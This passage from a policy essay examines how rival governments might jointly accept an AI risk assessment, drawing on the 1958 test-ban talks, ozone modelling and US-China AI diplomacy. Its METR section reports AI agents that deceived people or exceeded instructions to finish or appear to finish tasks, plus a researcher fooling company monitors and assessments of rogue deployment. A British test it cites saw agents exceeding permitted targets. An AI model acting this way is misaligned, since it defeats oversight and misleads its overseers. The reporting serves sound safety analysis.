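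The experts concluded that a workable system was technically feasible. They proposed 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten on ships, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events. The system would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still be indistinguishable from explosions of about that size.

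Both governments accepted the report, which was easier because they had chosen the experts themselves and had asked a question that sounded purely technical. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year, and talks on a treaty opened on 31 October.

But the seismic part of the report rested on data from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958, just before the talks opened, the United States set off several more in a series called Hardtack II, and they produced weaker seismic signals than Rainier had led the experts to expect. American scientists now thought that the proposed network could identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, four times the original figure. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had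 led the Western team in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data.

The change made cheating look much easier. Suppose 60 events a year could be secret tests and inspectors may visit 20 of them, chosen at random. A real test would have a one-in-three chance of being inspected. If better data showed that 120 events a year were suspicious, the chance would fall to one in six, and the treaty would need 40 inspections a year to bring it back to one in three.

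When the American side presented the new findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegation at first refused to discuss them and accused the United States of looking for a way out of the agreement. The suspicion was understandable, because the Soviet Union had never tested a bomb underground and had no data of its own to compare. The findings also supported an American demand for more inspections, which Moscow regarded as spying. The side that wanted more inspectors brought more bad news later in 1959, when the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion as much as 300-fold by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

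*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a technical conference at which Soviet and American scientists could no longer agree, splitting along national lines over instruments, theories and how to interpret the data. As far as anyone can tell, the Hardtack measurements were genuine, so an honest revision destroyed trust in a shared finding.

The technical talks may have done harm in another way. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reports that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, passed on a theory that Moscow lost interest in a ban after the 1958 conference showed Soviet scientists how far behind they were in nuclear weapons. This was one side's speculation about the other, but Emery and colleagues' model of AI races leads one to expect this problem, in which rivals who meet to discuss a danger learn who is ahead.

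By early 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was offering three. They could not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and is still not in force.

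The experts' original conclusion was better than it looked in 1959. The network they proposed would have far exceeded the performance that negotiators at the time thought a complete ban required. Larger groups of instruments at each station could also have recovered much of the lost sensitivity. But the report included no agreed procedure for revising its findings, so each revision started a new argument about motives. The two sides could, for example, have planned a joint series of test explosions and agreed in advance how the results would change the number of stations or inspections.

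### Comparing models of the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. By early 1987 governments were negotiating limits on CFCs, and the United States had presented its Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) forecasts of what different limits would achieve.

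The other delegates had no way to judge the forecasts, which came from a single simplified model, and nobody had run the same scenarios on another one. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) therefore invited seven scientists from Belgium, Norway, Britain and the United States to Würzburg, in West Germany, for two days in April. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) records what they did.

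UNEP and the chairman of the negotiations had chosen policies from the draft treaty, such as a freeze on CFCs or a 50% cut, and the EPA had turned them into nine scenarios. The scientists compared results from three American models, one Norwegian model and one Belgian model. If countries froze the two main CFCs and 80% of the developed world complied, the models predicted that the ozone layer would shrink by 6.1% to 10.2% by 2050. If the whole world froze emissions of all the relevant gases at 1990 levels, they predicted a loss below 2%. The EPA's simplified model tended to predict slightly less damage than the others, so delegates could see that the Americans had not picked a model that exaggerated the danger.

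The scientists warned against reading too much into this agreement. The models treated much of the chemistry in the same way, so a discovery about that chemistry could shift every prediction at once. The true figure could therefore be further from the middle of the 6.1% to 10.2% range than the 30% or so that the spread might suggest. This early warning about correlated errors applies equally to AI systems that learn from the same text.

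British scientists had reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. None of the models had predicted this loss, because they left out reactions that take place on icy clouds above the pole. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, recalled that during the talks most scientists still regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, possibly with a natural cause. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years.

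The Würzburg group found that the choice of scenario mattered more than the choice of model. The EPA had assumed that developing countries' use of CFCs would grow quickly from a disputed starting point, which had a large effect on the results. The scientists asked for six simpler scenarios to show the effect of such assumptions. Two of them were identical except that developing countries accounted for 25% of current use in one and 10% in the other. UNEP had the results ready within two weeks, in time for the next round of talks. Delegates who doubted the American assumptions could now see the results of using different ones.

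In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. American negotiators had asked for cuts of 95%, and European ones had wanted only a freeze. The treaty also required scientists to update governments regularly, so governments had an agreed way to respond to bad news from new measurements, unlike in Geneva. By 1990 they had agreed to phase out the main CFCs entirely, and *International Ozone-Layer Assessments* lists four rounds of changes to the treaty between 1990 and 1998. The ozone layer should recover within decades. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call it the only planetary system that humans have endangered and then begun to restore.

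### Payoffs or shared science

Ten years after Montreal, governments signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and it achieved far less. It would be natural to conclude that governments trusted ozone science more than climate science. The economist Scott Barrett, whose experiments on climate thresholds showed how uncertainty weakens cooperation, argues that the difference lay mainly in the payoffs. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, develops a similar argument and reproduces from Barrett's work the EPA's estimates of what the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs, in billions of 1985 dollars:

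| | Everyone follows the Montreal Protocol | Only the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States would gain $65 for every dollar it spent, even if no other country changed course. In RAND's terms, the belief threshold was zero, because American restraint did not depend on anyone else's. Other countries' cooperation was still worth $2.2 trillion to the United States, so it had good reason to seek a treaty.

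An influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the Kyoto Protocol's benefits to the United States at about $12 billion and its costs at about $325 billion. If that was right, the United States would have lost from the treaty even if every country complied, and greater trust in other countries would not have changed its decision. For the world as a whole, however, Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the benefits should exceed the costs, provided that countries cut emissions in the cheapest way.

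The behaviour of governments and companies fits this explanation. In the 1980s, European officials had the same ozone research as the Americans but called it speculative, and Britain, home to a major CFC exporter, was especially resistant. On climate change, Europe became more willing to act than the United States. The American chemical company DuPont dismissed the ozone theory in the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986, when it was making progress on substitutes. According to Benedick, the science was still quite unsettled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

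Even so, science and payoffs are hard to separate. The benefits the EPA estimated came mostly from a forecast that ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and that halving CFC use would reduce the number to 200,000. Anyone who rejected the atmospheric models would have put those benefits at zero. Under the accepted science, the danger from ozone loss was so large, and so cheap to avoid, that there was little to argue about in the payoffs.

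Sunstein acknowledges that the numbers depend on disputed assumptions and that the EPA may have wanted to make the treaty look good. In a comment on Sunstein (2008), Daniel Magraw objected that ozone depletion and climate change differ more than the comparison implies, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable for such problems. The comparison also covers only two treaties, which is a very small sample.

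The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also changed the payoffs. For many developing countries, cutting CFCs was not worth the cost, so richer countries paid them to take part. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that such sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game. According to a review of his book *Why Cooperate?*, the sanctions overcame both the temptation to leave the work to others and the fear of acting alone. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, similarly attributes Montreal's success to its sanctions and enforcement.

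An AI race looks more like climate change than ozone depletion in that holding back is expensive. The United States expected to spend $21 billion over many decades on replacing CFCs, whereas Amodei puts the commercial value of advanced AI at trillions of dollars a year. Restraint would be as easy to choose as it was under the Montreal Protocol only if a trusted assessment showed a very large danger or an affordable way to avoid it.

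The ozone forecasts also show that one country's restraint can achieve little in the long run. American cuts alone would have reduced the loss of ozone by 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but the loss by 2100 only from 50% to 49%, because other countries' emissions would have grown. The treaty was forecast to limit the loss by 2100 to 1.2%. A leading AI developer that slowed down alone might likewise reduce the danger only until its rivals caught up.

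### What carried acceptance, and what AI changes

Timing seems to have mattered in all four cases. The MIT model existed before delegates quarrelled over fees, and the RAINS team worked with governments for about a decade before the Oslo agreement. The chairman of the ozone talks helped choose the policies that the scientists tested. None of these tools first appeared as one side's evidence in a dispute, unlike the EPA's forecasts before Würzburg and the Hardtack data in 1959.

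Opponents could also change a model's assumptions and see how the results changed. An Indian delegate could ask about the effects of a fee India had proposed, and a Polish official could enter data on Polish coal. Sceptics could therefore test a result they doubted, which was more useful than rejecting it.

Neutral hosts probably helped, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient. Delegates accepted MIT's model, even though MIT was hardly neutral, after it had contradicted American claims as well as Indian ones. The finding that experts reached in neutral Geneva lasted only months. The Soviet side had no way in 1959 to produce the next piece of evidence itself. These lessons come from four well-known cases, and researchers may have forgotten models that met every condition and made no difference.

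Some of the conditions would be hard to meet with AI systems. An official could check part of RAINS with a pocket calculator, but nobody can read through an AI model's billions of numbers and see why it put the risk from racing at 14% rather than 8%. Technical checks can catch some kinds of bias without explaining the judgement. Sharing copies is also harder. Giving away 900 copies of RAINS did not help anyone to pollute, but a copy of a leading AI system could give a rival the advantage that both sides are racing for.

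AI systems could avoid both problems by building a small, explicit model instead of delivering a verdict. The model might have a few dozen inputs, such as how much testing time a slower pace would allow and how often safety methods fail on larger systems. The AI systems would propose a value for each input and give their evidence, and either government could change any value and rerun the model. In the earlier example with two national systems, an official could adjust the extra testing time and immediately see how much c changed. The model would contain no dangerous capabilities, so rivals could share it freely.

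This would make the disagreements visible but not necessarily smaller. Chemists can measure the sulphur in coal, whereas many inputs to an AI risk model would be judgements, and putting them into equations could make them look firmer than they are. The RAINS team could also regularly compare its predictions with measurements from monitoring stations, and lakes, unlike some AI systems, do not behave differently when they are being tested.

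The most serious difference may be how fast AI changes. Acid rain chemistry was the same in 1994 as in 1984, and the ozone treaty could rely on a scientific review every few years. Developers release new AI models every month, and any of them could undermine a joint assessment as Hardtack II undermined the experts' report. Often only the developer would have the data, as only the United States did in 1959, and the developer's government might well be the one asking to change the terms.

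Rivals could prepare for this by agreeing, at the time of the first assessment, on how to revise it: which tests developers will run on each new model, who will observe them, and how each possible result will change the estimates. A government could still suspect its rival of inventing the data, but it would already have accepted what the data would mean if real.

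## Who would have to build, run and accept the assessment

If one government built the AI assessor, supplied the data and announced the result, its rival would have little reason to believe it. Rivals would therefore have to share the work, and both would have to let it begin. They would also need cooperation from the companies that hold most of the evidence and, in the United States, decide how fast to build AI. By late 2026, four competing American developers had opened their best models to the same outside evaluator. The US and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but neither had agreed to accept anyone's findings about those risks.

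### Dividing the work

An assessment involves at least six jobs:

| Job | What it involves | Risk if one rival does it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Set the question, the deadline and the budget | It asks only questions whose answers suit it |
| Build | Choose the AI systems and the method | It builds in a bias |
| Host | Run the systems and keep the records | It reads secrets or alters results |
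| Supply evidence | Open models, test results and incident records | It leaves out whatever is embarrassing |
| Audit | Check the systems, the evidence and the reasoning | It overlooks its own side's errors |
| Sign | State publicly which findings it accepts | Nobody learns what the other side accepts |

Some jobs can safely be combined. For instance, the two governments could jointly commission the assessment and both sign it. It is riskier to let whoever supplies the evidence also select it. Suppose a company has five unreleased models, one of which hides its mistakes from testers. Auditors who pick three of the five at random have a 60% chance of including that model, but if the company picks the three, the chance could be zero.

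The signatories must also be able to act on what they sign. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that competing private companies drive American AI development, so talks on AI risk must include more people than arms-control talks did. A president could accept a finding that the head of a leading laboratory rejects. The developers would have to sign too, or the government would need legal power over them.

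### What companies have let outsiders see

The closest thing to a joint assessment of rival developers is the first Frontier Risk Report from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. It appeared in May 2026 and covers February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies use those models internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission.

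METR first tested the agents' abilities on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, the agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

It then looked at whether agents would attempt anything harmful. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

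A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its safeguards by acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thinks these models would find the monitors very hard to get past.

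METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Rivals could borrow much from METR's assessment. METR examined whole companies over a period, rather than one model at release, and it thinks others could repeat the exercise regularly. However, its conclusions describe the danger at one point in time and do not include an estimate of c, the extra danger from racing.

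All four companies are also American, and each chose to take part. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, which may reassure the British government and the EU more than the Chinese government. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, both without the company's involvement. Anyone can test a published model, but METR could not see DeepSeek's unreleased models or how the company's staff used them.

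In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Overall, it judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. Outsiders have good reason to believe this result, because Anthropic had no commercial motive to praise a competitor.

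These cross-tests were limited to models that were already public, and they dated quickly. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially less prone to flattery, one of the faults the tests looked for.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see new models earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. METR's weeks inside Anthropic suggest that evaluators working on site can find a lot. But an evaluator who may report only to the company's managers gives the company's rivals no assurance. Before embedded evaluators could contribute to a joint assessment, the companies would have to agree on what the evaluators may tell people outside the company, and how soon.

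### Five possible arrangements

Rivals could give the work to a UN body, a joint US-China body, the network of national AI institutes, a neutral host, or independent evaluators who work across companies. None seems able to do all six jobs.

| Arrangement | Who would trust it | Evidence it could see | How fast it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Most governments, but not the current US one | Mostly public evidence | Months for a brief, probably longer if governments approve the text |
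| Joint US-China body | Both governments, if they have equal control | Potentially both sides' secrets | Quickly when relations are good, not at all when they are bad |
| Network of national AI institutes | Mainly the United States and its partners | Models that companies submit, and some government secrets | Days or weeks for a test, longer for a joint finding |
| Neutral host | Both governments, if the host depends on neither | Whatever each side chooses to send | Slow to set up, then quick |
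| Independent evaluators | The companies that invite them, and many Western governments | Internal models and records, by invitation | About two to three months |

The UN's scientific panel on AI would be better at publicising a finding than producing one, because it has no right to see company records.

A joint US-China body is the only arrangement guaranteed to bring the two most important signatories together. Each government could supply secrets through a confidential intermediary. But either could stop the work by withdrawing, and other countries might suspect the two of dividing the technology between themselves. The body would also need the right staff. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that a 2024 meeting between the two governments in Geneva stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with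 technical experts.

National institutes have such experts. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched a network of these institutes in 2024, without China. The British institute has shown that one government body can test competing companies' models and keep the companies' information confidential. On 3 August 2026, it told OpenAI that models from two companies had gone beyond their permitted targets during a cybersecurity exercise that began nine days earlier. This happened 19 times, and two of those events involved an OpenAI model. In its account, OpenAI refers to the company behind the other 17 only as "another lab".

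A neutral host would be hard to find. IIASA had members from both sides of the Cold War when it built its acid rain model. Today, Switzerland, which hosted the 2024 talks, would be easier for Beijing to accept than Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Both of those countries joined a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asked about the agreement, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

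The most workable plan probably combines several of these bodies. Independent evaluators could gather evidence inside American companies, and a Chinese counterpart could do the same in Chinese ones. Each country's national institute could audit its own side's evidence and let the other country's inspectors repeat a sample of the tests. A small joint group would then run the two national AI systems, compare the results and ask both governments to sign the assessment. The UN panel would receive a public version. China may have no organisation with access to several competing companies, as METR has, so this plan depends on Beijing creating or permitting one.

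### What competition law allows

Companies that cooperate on safety may break competition law. In the United States, some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or jointly limit output, are illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to share safety tests probably falls under the rule of reason, but one to stop training larger models looks much more like a limit on output.

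Uncertainty about this line itself deters coordination. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside leading laboratories that collaboration would attract regulators in the United States and abroad. It notes that Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. A Lawfare article recommends that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission restore and update their guidance, so that companies know the rule of reason will apply to good-faith safety research. It also proposes new laws to protect such work. In a later Lawfare article, the same author argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but is also the kind of collaboration most likely to raise competition concerns.

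*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways in which developers might stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
3. A single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

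The single auditor comes closest to a jointly trusted assessment, but it still relies on an agreement between competitors. Companies would be legally safer if assessors gave them all the same finding and each decided independently how to respond, but each would again have to guess what its competitors would do. A legal requirement avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that obeys the law has not made a deal with its rivals. American developers may therefore need their government to do more than sign the assessment before they can safely act on it together.

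### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have approached the subject slowly. They agreed in 2023 to hold official talks on AI, met in Geneva in May 2024, and affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The official talks then lapsed until President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive them.

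At their next summit, in Washington that September, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both texts commit the governments only to exchanging views on risks and benefits.

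Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the dialogue. Both also negotiate on trade, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that officials prepared the next round through the two countries' trade talks. This brings AI issues to senior officials, but it also means that negotiators could agree to sign a joint assessment with an alarming finding in return for a lower tariff. Observers would then learn little from the signature about what the government believed.

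Reports differ on whether the warning channel is running. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood that it was. In mid-November, VOA cited a Reuters report that it was not yet operational and that senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

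Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. A joint assessment would need the same groundwork, because assessors cannot work out how often AI agents escape control if companies in only one country report escapes.

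Bessent raised expectations a little in a speech on 10 November, when he said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He added that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. Shared testing methods would bring a joint assessment closer, because each side could then interpret the other's results.

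Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

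The next day, Bessent announced on television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would put "joint guardrails" in place, and he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). These remarks are more encouraging than Trump's speech at the summit. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

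Without an agreed written text, neither government can be sure what the other accepted. One might take "involved" to mean that a human approves each strike, while the other takes it to mean that a human approves the operation and the AI selects the targets. A joint assessment would contain many statements that are harder to interpret, so the two governments would have to agree on written wording. They have not done so even for this simpler statement.

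The understanding also depends heavily on two men. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A rival planning several years of restraint would want to know what happens when they are no longer in charge. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November.

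### A Chinese proposal for shared terms

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong suggested in more detail what the dialogue could do. He directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean journalist Choi describes the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, drawing on the South China Morning Post.

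Liu wants the two countries to begin with a common language for AI risk. AI changes too fast, he argues, for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. Instead of abstract red lines, he suggests a system in which the response becomes stronger or weaker as the risk changes. Governments, companies and researchers would need shared answers to three questions:

- How independently must an AI act before its autonomy counts as dangerous?
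- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- As risk grows, when should developers slow down or stop training?

The number of incidents in the British cybersecurity test depends on how an incident is defined. The institute recorded 19 if the term covers any agent that exceeded its instructions, but none if it covers only agents that broke into a real organisation's systems, because all of the targets were simulated. Two governments using different definitions could look at the same records and reach opposite conclusions about how often AI escapes control.

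Liu wants a minimum framework for managing risk that would survive more intense competition. He does not ask the countries to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. This fits well with the arrangement in which each country runs its own system and they compare the results. His willingness to put stopping training on the agenda is also notable because his institute is so close to China's security services.

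But officials may tolerate a think tank's proposal without intending to adopt it. Liu also says that American companies should lead in disclosing information about risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. Washington could answer that Chinese developers also disclose too little. A column in Jewish World Review reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety results with a model in the past year. If each side waited for the other to disclose first, they would have little information to describe in the common language.

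Other Chinese researchers have made compatible suggestions. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, recommends that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies in Beijing, proposes organising the talks around the International AI Safety Report's three groups of risks. Both governments would then start from categories that American and Chinese scientists have already used.

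On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiation. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to discuss what they should do if humans lose control of the most advanced models. A shared vocabulary would serve both aims without committing anyone to slow down, so it is probably the easiest part of a joint assessment to obtain, though it would change little by itself.

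### Why neither government wants to slow down

The American government's public position is that it must keep its lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent described American frontier laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He also said he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

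If Trump means this literally, he thinks second place is worth nothing. In the running example from RAND's model, that would reduce the follower's payoff from 20 to 0 and raise the gain from pulling ahead from 16 to 20. With c still at 25, an American government that believed this would need to be 80% confident that China would show restraint before doing so itself, up from 64%.

China has not endorsed a slowdown either. Xi's call for human control and coordination does not commit China to any particular pace, and China has reasons to be wary of agreeing to a shared pace. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A joint pause might end with the chip controls still in place. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it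 can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

American confidence in being ahead of China may have helped start the talks. Bessent said in May that the United States could have a constructive discussion with China because it was ahead, and that he doubted it would if China were far ahead, according to Insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise thinks Trump's belief in an American lead makes him freer to approve discussions. If so, an assessment showing that China had caught up could make Washington less interested in the process while strengthening the case for restraint.

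In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan said that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That seems right on the evidence so far. The two governments could still produce a joint assessment without a treaty, but each will expect the other to use any finding they both accept as an argument for restraint. A government that has already decided to race may refuse to sign the assessment for that reason alone.

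### What developers have promised

American developers have moved further than their government. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories of the July employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", do not want a pause now. He said the companies want the option to pause later, with support from a third party. A trusted assessment could help them judge when a pause is needed.

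Within a few months, Dario Amodei has moved from proposing regulation to proposing that AI development be paced. In June, his company, Anthropic, put forward a framework for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also meet a second size test, such as earning over $500 million from AI, according to The Decoder. Outside auditors would check the developers' work, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, ANI reported, but the other two proposals depend on others.

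Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require a company to slow down when an auditor finds something alarming. It might still be useful, because it gives the main American developers a reason to have auditors in place before anyone negotiates with China about what those auditors may report.

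A company that expects never to face a pause risks little by making these promises. It risks more by admitting an outsider who may find something embarrassing, so METR's access is more persuasive than signatures on a letter. The most persuasive step would be for a company to agree in advance to publish an embedded evaluator's conclusions, whatever they were.

### Whose refusal would defeat the scheme

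Refusing to sign, supply evidence or hold back would each do a different kind of damage. If either the United States or China refused to sign, a few companies or allied governments could still use the findings, but the two leading powers would have no common knowledge of what each accepted. A leading developer could do comparable harm by withholding its internal models. Its government could compel it to cooperate, though, so the company's refusal need not end the assessment unless the government allows it.

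A developer outside the scheme is a different problem, because it might create the danger while everyone else holds back. In RAND's model, suppose there is a probability r that an outsider will do so even if both countries show restraint, and that the outsider does not win the race. Restraint then removes only (1 − r)c of expected loss, and the belief threshold becomes

q* = g / ((1 − r)c)

With g at 16, the outsider has this effect:

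| Chance that an outsider creates the danger anyway (r) | Belief threshold if c = 25 | Belief threshold if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 71% | 44% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 91% | 57% |
| 40% | None: racing is always better | 67% |

The two countries can tolerate an outsider if r is below 36% when c is 25, or up to 60% when c is 40. So they don't need the outsider's consent if the outsider is far enough behind. Assessors could estimate r along with the danger.

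Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, are the most likely to push r up, because nobody can recall the copies of a released model even if a government stops the company from training its next one. The risk already differs between developers. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. But even if an open-weight developer refuses to hold back, assessors can test its released models without permission, as METR did with DeepSeek's.

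Rules that exempt smaller developers may leave part of this gap open. A company could fall below the revenue threshold in Anthropic's framework and still release a model close to the frontier. The two governments could deal with most such companies at home if both wanted to, because the leading open-weight developers are mainly Chinese and American. Beijing would probably be asked to give up more, since open models are central to Chinese companies' strategy abroad.

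States outside the talks matter less at first, because few of them have developers near the frontier. They would matter more the longer a slowdown lasted, as computing power became cheaper and companies looked for places to move. Several of them, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, already belong to the American supply-chain group, so Washington has a way to press them to cooperate. Beijing may see the same group as a means of containing China. Other countries would be more likely to accept the finding if Washington and Beijing invited them to inspect the method early, rather than presenting them with a result the two had already settled.

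## From an accepted finding to a slowdown that holds

Suppose the United States and China have both signed an assessment that puts c, the extra danger from racing, at 25. Each government knows the danger and knows that the other accepts the estimate, but neither knows what the other will train next month. They still need a way to check on each other, a response agreed in advance, and a reason not to cheat.

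How bad the finding is determines what inspections must achieve. If g, the gain from pulling ahead, is still 16, each country needs to be at least 64% sure of its rival's restraint, and inspections can provide that confidence. If c is only 10, racing is the better choice even against a cautious rival, so inspections must catch cheating early enough for the other country to remove the incentive to cheat.

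A promise alone is unlikely to be enough in either case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Once the United States had that AI, it might gain so much by breaking the pledge that a penalty that looks heavy today would seem trivial. The officials in charge by then might also have different goals from those who made the pledge. A promise to pause could fail for the same reasons.

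### The threat to race again

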